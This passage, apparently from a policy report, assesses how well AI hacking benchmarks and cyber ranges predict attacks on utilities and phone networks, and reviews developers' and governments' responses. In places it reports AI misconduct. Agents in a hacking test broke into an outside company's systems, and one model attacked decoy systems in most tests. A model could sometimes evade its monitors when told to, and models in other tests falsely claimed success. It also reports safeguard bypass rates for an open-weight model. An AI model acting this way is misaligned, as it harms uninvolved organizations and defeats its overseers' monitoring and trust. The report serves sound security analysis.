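Many tests also give the agent initial access, which makes a big difference to the results. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports results for 18 models on a test network, with and without a stolen employee login. Four models took full control of the network, but only Claude Mythos did so without the login. Starting with a login can be realistic, though, because stolen credentials are common in real industrial intrusions.

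Testers usually restore the network after each attempt, so a failed attempt doesn't make the next one harder. At a real company, staff might change their passwords after the first failed attack, and a controller that the agent broke in one attempt would still be broken in the next.

Scores on older flaws may not carry over to new ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench but only 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, and the model may also have seen material about the older ones in training.

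Physical processes in tests are also simpler than real ones. In PLCBench, for example, agents could keep adjusting a simulated tank or heater with no operator watching.

AISI's Zero Energy range, which two OpenAI models solved in late 2026, addresses some of these objections. The models started without a login, and the network had encrypted internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators. But Zorz reports that the builders switched off one Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and that the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. The network also had no cloud services, which most organizations rely on.

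Other omissions may have made Zero Energy harder to attack than a real network. It had no employees to trick and none of the old, half-forgotten equipment that builds up in most companies.

### Why tests may understate the danger

Time and token limits can stop an agent before it succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, which an attacker with a few hundred dollars can afford. *AgentCyberRange* stops every attempt after two hours, so it would have recorded a run like that as a failure.

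Most tests also use a simple harness (the software around the model) and no human help. Zorz reports that AISI expects a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the model could all improve on the Zero Energy results. In real attacks, a person usually chooses the target and can redirect the agent when it gets stuck.

Results also go out of date quickly. Within about a month, a newer version of Mythos Preview did much better on AISI's ranges than the first. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer."

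The same jump appears on software that organizations use. In FrontierCyber, a test by the security company Irregular, models attack current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, compared with 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On medium challenges, the rate rose from 15 to 30 percent. This is some of the best evidence that progress on ranges reflects a real gain in ability.

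Recent attacks suggest that weaker models are already good enough for many targets. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the British cyber agency's account of AI agents attacking organizations' internet-facing services in quick succession. The attacks took down some services and gave the attackers a foothold in some systems. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses with common tools, and used either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency considers the attacks' speed, persistence and low cost new.

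Whether tests understate or overstate the danger depends on the attacker's aim. They probably understate the danger from a thief, who can skip any company that actively defends itself. A saboteur who wants to shut down a particular plant has to deal with its staff, safeguards and layout, and tests may overstate that danger because they leave most of these out.

### A harder set of networks

*AgentCyberRange*, which researchers at Fudan University released in June 2026, is designed to avoid several of these weaknesses. One part contains 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. The other has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, of which 113 are decoys, so an agent has to work out which machines are worth attacking.

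GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, did best of the six systems. It solved an average of 16.1 percent of the web tasks and 31.7 percent of the network tasks over three attempts. It solved 28.2 percent of the web tasks and 43.9 percent of the network tasks at least once in those attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 came second on the network tasks with 15.0 percent, not counting 12 attempts that it refused to continue.

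Agents often failed because they didn't explore far enough. GPT-5.5 found 35 percent of the web flaws that were two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11 percent of those six away. On the networks, agents spent much of their effort on machines with no weakness. After breaking into a machine, they also tended not to search it properly for information that would help them reach the next one. An agent that searches this poorly would do badly in a plant, where an attacker needs to learn about the site from drawings and records.

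Hints helped a lot. GPT-5.5's success rate rose to 33.0 percent on the web flaws when it was told their location and type, and to 46.3 percent on the networks when it was given details of their weaknesses. A skilled human operator or an insider might supply similar information, so the scores without hints probably understate what a person and an agent could do together. Even with detailed hints, the best system failed more than half the tasks.

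Some of the networks in *AgentCyberRange* have defenses, including antivirus software, traps that look like useful machines, and a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious behavior. When antivirus software deleted an agent's malicious file, the agent could often alter the file and regain access. Agents were much worse at staying hidden, and repeatedly triggered the traps and left warnings in the logs. *AgentCyberRange* doesn't compare the same network with and without its defenses, so it can't show how much the defenses reduced the agents' success.

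The test's limits also partly explain the low scores. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes per network attempt, so the two-hour cutoff must have ended many of its runs. None of the six systems was among the best by December, and the models that solved Zero Energy combined what they learned from different machines, which these agents failed to do. The test is better evidence of what was difficult for agents in mid-2026 than of what will stop them now.

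### A ranking that depends on the harness

Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index scores each model out of 100. Half the score measures how far the model gets in an attack on a company-style network, and half measures how well it finds flaws in compiled software. Booz Allen scores the attacks using the network's records rather than the model's account, which avoids the false claims of success found in other tests. Booz Allen calls the network defended, but it describes sensors that recorded the attacks rather than anyone who responded to them.

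Claude Mythos led the initial September 2026 rankings with 80 points, followed by Grok-4.5 with 49. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 with 13 points. The models had no harness beyond the ability to issue commands one at a time. When Booz Allen gave Claude Sonnet what the company describes as a relatively simple attack harness, the model rivaled Mythos.

Booz Allen published no score for Sonnet 5 with the harness, so The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* goes further than the evidence when it says the harness closed a gap of 67 points. Sonnet 5 scored 27 for attacks and zero for finding flaws. If the harness raised its attack score to Mythos's 86 and left its flaw-finding score at zero, its total would be 43, putting it in fourth place. The harness may have closed most of the gap in carrying out attacks but not the gap in discovering new flaws.

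Still, the result casts serious doubt on the ranking. A company that blocked only the top five models would be exposed to an attacker with a lower-ranked model and competent engineering. Booz Allen hasn't measured Chinese or open-weight models with a harness designed for them.

Refusals also varied with the setup. OpenAI's general model refused a task that required it to avoid detection, but a version tuned for cybersecurity carried it out. A low score can therefore reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability.

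Nearly all the models found a flaw that the testers had planted in a small program, but nine leading models scored zero on a real, unpublished flaw in a large software library. One examined the right component and decided it was safe. Booz Allen also writes that Anthropic's best models identified the real flaw and that Mythos 5 could exploit it, which seems to contradict the zeros. The Next Web suggests that the zeros refer to the scoring rather than to every attempt. Or Mythos may not have been one of the nine. Exactly nine other models scored above zero for finding flaws, none higher than 43, while Mythos scored 74. These scores would make sense if the two flaws counted about equally and only Mythos got credit for the real one.

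The October update expanded the index to 30 models and ranked Claude Opus 5 first. Opus 5 took full control of the network in every attempt, with and without a login. Booz Allen counted three models at what it calls the autonomous frontier. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks, though models that refuse may still help find flaws. GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model that people can run on their own computers, scored 70 for attacks, compared with 47 for the best Chinese model in September. The update still tested models without a harness, although Booz Allen concluded that this understates the risk.

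The same models rank differently in other tests. Opus 5 did much worse than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests. GLM-5.2 took full control of Booz Allen's network, but it didn't complete any multi-stage attacks in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). Results that don't carry over from one test network to another can't precisely predict how a model would perform on a real one.

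### What happens when someone fights back

Authorized attacks by human testers on real, defended utilities provide a useful baseline. In August 2026 CISA said its red team, staff who test organizations by attacking them, had used the same methods against a government services body and a water and wastewater operator at the same time. The team took over the office network at both and reached the systems each had named as most sensitive, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026).

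At one of the two organizations, staff noticed the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines within 2 to 20 minutes, though this didn't keep the red team out permanently. At the other, nobody responded to the real alarms, which were lost among thousands of false ones. A test range with no defenders therefore imitates some critical infrastructure fairly well, but the best-run sites poorly.

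A fast response matters more when the attacker is an AI agent. Daws reported that agents in Booz Allen's industrial laboratory breached the control network in just over 16 minutes, so a 20-minute response could come too late.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, tested AI agents as defenders. They ran an attacking agent against several simulated networks, then repeated the attacks with a second agent that could strengthen the machines' defenses, watch for intruders and respond. The table compares two defending models, Claude Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini, a smaller model that can run on an organization's own computers.

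| Simulated network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two test networks (6 and 30 machines) | All flags captured | No flags captured, with the best strategy | Matched Opus 4.6 in the strategies tested |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines taken | None taken | None taken |
| Company exercise | 11 of 13 machines taken | 45 percent fewer taken, at a third of the speed | 11 of 13 taken |

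An active defender can evidently take the same attacker from complete success to complete failure. But the company exercise shows that having a defender isn't enough. As the defender, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, then failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' summary says that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55 percent, but it leaves out this run.

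The defenders also had advantages that a plant's staff would lack. In one strategy, a single agent had full control of every machine and could change settings without approval. Nobody was using the networks for work, so a mistaken block did no harm. In a plant, disconnecting a controller could stop the process and cause the outage the attacker wanted.

Commercial security products complicate the comparison further. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) points out that leading products for protecting individual computers now contain autonomous AI components whose workings customers can't see. An agent that evades simple antivirus software on a range may not evade these products, and results against one product are weak evidence about another.

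Small differences in the chance of detection at each step can have large effects on a long attack. If each step had a 1 percent chance of provoking a response that ends the attack, an agent would get through 32 steps undisturbed about 72 percent of the time (0.99³²). At 5 percent per step, it would do so only about 19 percent of the time. Most tests effectively set the chance at zero, so they can't distinguish a careful agent from a reckless one.

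### Who pays for the evidence

Many organizations that publish these results have a commercial interest in them. Booz Allen, which sells a product for disrupting AI attackers, reports that such methods cut attackers' success by more than 95 percent in its own tests. The Next Web notes that nobody has independently verified the figure. Booz Allen is also a large government contractor and could profit from the policies it recommends, which include binding deadlines for infrastructure operators, a national testing program and more American work on offensive AI.

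Alias Robotics makes alias2-mini and employs several of the researchers who tested it. In *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, the company advertises "total attack prevention" in "multiple military-grade configurations." The paper reports complete prevention in one military-grade exercise, so the advertisement may be counting the two defending models separately. The paper seems more trustworthy than the advertisement, especially where it describes how the company's own model failed.

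AI developers have mixed incentives. A high hacking score shows that a model is capable, but it may also lead to restrictions. Developers can also promote their models as defensive tools. Nozomi Networks, which sells industrial security products, has joined an Anthropic program to help infrastructure operators use AI. Such partnerships give both sides a reason to emphasize the danger of hacking and the value of AI in defending against it. They also give developers access to people who know how plants work, which could lead to better tests.

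AISI doesn't sell security products, but it depends on developers for early access to models. SpecterOps, the American security company that helped build Zero Energy, sells ready-made ranges and quotes AISI's thanks in its *Cyber Ranges for AI*. The company benefits when people take range results seriously, but it has no obvious reason to prefer that a model succeed or fail.

Government agencies have reason to be cautious, because they are likely to face more criticism for missing a threat than for exaggerating one. After the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations." The test used one small network with nobody responding to alarms, which would be weak evidence on its own for such a broad claim, but the agency had also seen agents attack real organizations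 in November.

A result can be true even if the tester has a stake in it, but that stake matters most when outsiders can't check the work. Frenos, for example, didn't name the models in its planning test. Withholding the names may keep attackers from learning which model to use, but it also prevents others from repeating the test or judging whether a newer model would do better. Testers could give the details to an independent body without publishing them.

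### What a test would need to predict disruption

A test that could predict real disruption would have to meet several conditions at once:

- The network includes offices, suppliers' remote connections and industrial or telecom equipment, at a realistic size. The agent hasn't seen it before and starts either outside it or with one stolen login.
- Staff monitor the network with commercial security products and can cut the agent off. Getting caught can end the attempt, and anything the agent breaks stays broken.
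- A plant has an independent safety system and operators who can take manual control. A phone network has engineers who can restore service and connections to other operators.
- Success means a loss of service that customers would notice, such as several hours without water or phone calls. Changing a setting or obtaining a password doesn't count.
- The agent has a good harness and a budget that a serious attacker could afford. Some runs include a human operator, and people without AI attempt the same attack for comparison.
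- Testers use several different sites, repeat the attack many times at each, and rerun the test when a major new model appears. They report the model version, harness, budget, defenses and every failure.

Testers would also have to check that the test network resembles those at real utilities. CISA's red team could help, since it already attacks working utilities with permission. If the team did about as well on the test network as it does at real utilities, an agent's score on that network would be a reasonable guide to the danger. If the team found the test network much easier, the agent's score would probably overstate the danger.

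## Who could use this ability, and how are developers and governments responding?

Well-funded states could break into utilities and phone companies before AI agents existed, so the bigger effect of agents may be to let more people do it. How many more depends on how much skill an agent's user needs, what an attempt costs, and whether capable models are available without working safeguards. Test results on these points have started to affect which models developers release and to whom.

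### What novices can do with an agent

AISI commissioned the research organization RAND to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomized trial, in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI.

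The challenges included three complete attacks. Nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI.

Most of the measured effects were not statistically significant. If about half the participants were novices, roughly 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. With groups that small, the margin of error on the difference between them is around 20 points, so the trial could have missed a fairly large effect.

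AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them basic skills or the motivation to keep going. Refusals by the AI slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI got at least one refusal, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-up messages.

The participants used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out each suggestion themselves. RAND researchers later gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck.

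Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. No novices took part in the second study, so this is an inference, but a reasonable one given how little the researchers contributed. In at least one run, the model also benefited from progress that a different model had left on the target.

The challenges were puzzles that nobody was defending. A novice attacking a real company would also have to choose a target, notice when the agent was wrong and avoid getting caught. Still, the French-speaking attacker who robbed an insurer and 13 town halls in 2026 seems to have succeeded with very little skill. The two RAND studies suggest that a novice with an agent could attempt to break into a water plant, but they did not test whether the novice would know what to do with the pumps.

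### How far behind are open-weight models?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban customers and withdraw the model. It loses these options permanently when it publishes the weights. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

In July 2026 AISI put this delay at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated office network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) independently found that the model's hacking ability is about equal to that of Opus 4.6.

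The open-weight models were also cheaper. The table gives AISI's cost estimates at the developers' advertised prices. Each task figure covers only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time.

| Pair compared | Range run of 100 million tokens | Average short task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

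An attacker could buy about 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. That helps an attacker who is scanning thousands of companies for an easy victim. It helps less against one difficult network, because V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and repeated runs don't help if the model always stalls at the same step.

In July, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot planned to publish its weights. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

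Kimi K3's one complete run of the range came only about three months after AISI announced that Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

Another Chinese company, Z.ai, took more precautions with GLM-5.3 in August. It delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards, and let selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, Baptista and Chen reported. Critics replied that safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model.

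In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers also found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and benefits from the comparison. However, they note that CAISI had already ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

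Less than five months separated Mythos Preview from GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer delay for GLM-5.3, based on Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks. The estimates measure different things, so they don't clearly show whether the gap is still closing.

The estimates that open-weight models trail the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months come mostly from general hacking tests. The gap may be wider for industrial targets, since the best open-weight model in Frenos's planning test succeeded about 36 percent of the time and the three leaders about 90 percent. If the lag is the same for industrial targets, an open-weight model should match Mythos Preview's May result on Cooling Tower between September and December 2026, but this is a rough guess. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat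 Mythos Preview's big jump, and several newer closed models had failed on Cooling Tower as of July.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI sorts its models by how much damage they could do, under rules it calls the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the highest level for hacking, "Critical," if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working exploits for them, with no human help.
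- It can invent a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, when a person supplies only a broad goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so.

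According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra might have seen ExploitBench's flaws in training, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws in the same part of the Chrome browser, disclosed between June and August. Astra took full control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

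This evidence mostly concerns the first condition. A browser and an operating system are a small sample of "many" critical systems, so OpenAI must have used some judgment, and perhaps caution, in applying its own rule. Better evidence on the second condition came in December, when AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, with its hacking safeguards disabled, had found its own way through Zero Energy.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The public version refuses many hacking requests. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the model's advanced hacking abilities, and planned to extend access to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

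That still leaves 8.5 percent, and if each attempt had that chance of success independently, someone who tried ten times would get through at least once about 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). In addition to refusals, OpenAI therefore scans conversations for misuse and makes the model stricter for accounts it considers risky. An attacker who keeps trying may lose the account before finding a way through.

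OpenAI also has to guard against models attacking systems without permission. Earlier in 2026, agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, and OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. It later set up decoys to test whether models would do this again. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted them in 56 percent of tests, and Astra in none. But OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to.

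### Anthropic's head start for defenders

Anthropic faced the same decision five months earlier. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how the company announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but withheld it from commercial release. Only members of Project Glasswing could use it, and only for defense. Fasano and colleagues explain that Anthropic expected other models to catch up and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws first.

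The first round of Anthropic's Mythos rollout included around 50 organizations. Suppliers of industrial systems were unhappy to be left out, according to Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026), and GSMA, the mobile operators' association, had the same complaint. In June Anthropic added about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including operators and vendors in power, water and communications. By then members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic expands AI cybersecurity programme for critical infrastructure*.

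The utilities and phone companies that joined in June had a head start of less than three months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August. A plant that can install updates only during a planned shutdown might not have had a chance to install any in that time.

Anthropic's later releases look more like OpenAI's, because both companies now sell a strong model to the public and reserve its most dangerous skills for vetted customers. In June, Anthropic made much of Mythos Preview's ability widely available in Claude Fable 5, which passes certain sensitive requests to the older Opus 4.8. It offered another model, Mythos 5, to a smaller group of defenders and infrastructure providers, according to WaterISAC's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5*. This approach gives ordinary users most of the benefit, but the safeguards must continually prevent misuse by the public, whereas anyone outside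 Glasswing had to get access to Mythos Preview before they could misuse it.

### No separate threshold for plants or phone networks

OpenAI's two conditions refer to well-protected or critical systems in general. The evidence it published on September 1 came from a browser and an operating system, with no mention of industrial controllers or mobile cores. Dragos points out that developers have mostly built and tested AI flaw-finding on IT systems.

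Anthropic comes closer to testing industrial systems. It worked with PNNL on the model water plant, but it describes the project as exploring defensive uses, and the project did not determine whether a model was safe to release. The industrial evidence in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 is AISI's results on Cooling Tower, so it came from a government institute rather than from Anthropic. No developer appears to publish a comparable test on a phone network or to have a release threshold specific to either sector.

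A general threshold makes sense if hacking skill carries over from one kind of system to another. A model that can break into a well-protected browser can probably get through most utilities' office networks. But the word "hardened" in OpenAI's definition is a problem, because many industrial systems are not hardened. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI never rated Critical, succeeded in most of its PLCBench attempts without needing a software flaw. A model could stay below OpenAI's highest level and still be able to do harm at a plant whose controllers accept any command.

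A separate industrial threshold would be hard to test against because developers would need realistic plants, and few exist. Safeguards strict enough to stop an attacker from asking about a control system could also block an engineer trying to repair one. Developers could at least run the existing industrial tests before each major release and publish the scores, which would show whether general hacking tests are a good substitute.

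### A flaw found is not a flaw fixed

Operators can use the same models to find their own weaknesses, but they still have to fix them. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Project Glasswing had uncovered many flaws but had not yet reduced the risk enough. In June, it had already said that the slow steps were reporting flaws to the right people, verifying them and fixing them, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*. Plants and phone networks are slower than most to fix flaws because installing an update can interrupt service.

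A published fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could do this with the Firefox browser for about $1,000 in computing costs. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. This would probably be harder with an industrial controller, because its source code, unlike Firefox's, usually isn't public.

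Faster exploit development makes the biggest difference to organizations that used to update quickly enough, such as a well-run phone operator. In a hypothetical case, an attacker used to need 30 days to turn a fix into an exploit, and AI cuts this to one day. Someone who updates a browser after 35 days would be exposed for 34 days instead of 5, almost seven times as long. A plant that waits 180 days for its next shutdown would be exposed for 179 days instead of 150, an increase of only 19 percent, because it was already exposed most of the time. For a slow plant, the greater danger is that many more people can now write the exploit.

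Using AI to find more flaws has limited value for a plant that can't stop to fix them until spring. A model may be more useful for finding controllers exposed to the internet, spotting suppliers' forgotten logins, or identifying the few flaws that can't wait. The plant can remedy most of these problems without stopping the process.

### Programs for utilities

In 2026, governments and AI companies started several programs for operators that can't afford to do their own security work. A June 2 executive order set up a central channel for infrastructure operators, the US government and AI companies to share information and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. It also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, according to S&P Global. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned electric utilities, has its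 own program to assess the security of members' office and industrial systems.

On September 3, the day it released Astra, OpenAI announced a larger commitment of $1 billion in subsidized access to its models, training and technical help for essential services around the world, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). A related program, Daybreak for America, offers models to local governments, water systems and electricity providers. OpenAI wants small utilities to use them to review old code, analyze suspicious activity, and write and test fixes. The $1 billion is partly a discount on OpenAI's own product, so it may cost the company much less than that.

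Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, announced on October 8, works through companies that already protect industrial systems, including Dragos, Nozomi Networks, Booz Allen and Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers. Anthropic provides models, threat research and on-site engineers. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, says it is unclear how the partners will test and install fixes without disrupting utilities, or who will pay for the computing.

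Going through specialists seems sensible, because they know which changes a plant can tolerate. But a small water utility that can't afford Dragos's services gains little from Dragos having a better model. OpenAI's direct approach could reach more of these utilities, though Axios notes that many also lack workers who understand how to protect physical systems. Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute have launched a foundation for American utilities, one of several recent efforts that Sabin says lower costs and provide resources.

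Phone operators are less prominent in these programs than power and water companies. Some communications companies belong to Glasswing, but Anthropic has not named the members it added in June, so it isn't clear how many members run mobile networks. Large operators can presumably buy access to the models, but a subsidy for AI doesn't help much with their harder problem, which is old equipment that its makers no longer update.

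The US government had spent the previous year cutting resources at CISA, the agency that would normally coordinate such work, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency's new plan, published in October, focuses on areas such as suppliers' security and mentions AI only briefly. That may be a smaller gap than it seems, because stolen supplier logins are a common way into plants with or without AI.

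### Will attackers or defenders gain more?

Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, made the optimistic case to a congressional subcommittee in June. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) argues that defenders can use AI to attack their own systems first, write and test fixes, sort through large numbers of alerts, and rewrite old programs in safer languages. The forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it has an interest in presenting AI as part of the solution.

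Meserole also told the subcommittee that the new models' abilities followed a long trend and should not have been a surprise. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on a programming test would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent within a year. The leading models reached about 80 percent before Mythos scored 93 percent. That score looks close to the forecast, though it means the share of tasks the best model failed fell from about 20 percent to 7 percent within months. AISI, which tests hacking directly, counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps it has seen. The disagreement matters to utilities because a steady trend gives them time to plan around their shutdowns, while a sudden jump does not.

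CISA's acting chief was more pessimistic and called major disruptions of critical infrastructure inevitable (Geller, 2026, *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*). Geller writes that American policy has been moving from preventing attacks toward recovering from them. Recovery has the advantage of working against any attacker, including one with an AI model that nobody has tested. For example, the water plant in Minot kept running because its staff knew how to operate it by hand.

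Even Meserole expects small operators in water, energy and local government to be hit hard. Skilled attackers used to ignore many of them because the reward was too small for the effort, so their weak security did little harm. Automation removes much of that effort.

Unlike a browser maker, defenders of an industrial plant can give a model drawings and settings that an attacker would have to steal, and they can ask the plant's engineers when the drawings are wrong. A large refinery with its own security staff could use this advantage now, but a town's water department may have its drawings only on paper and nobody with time to scan them.
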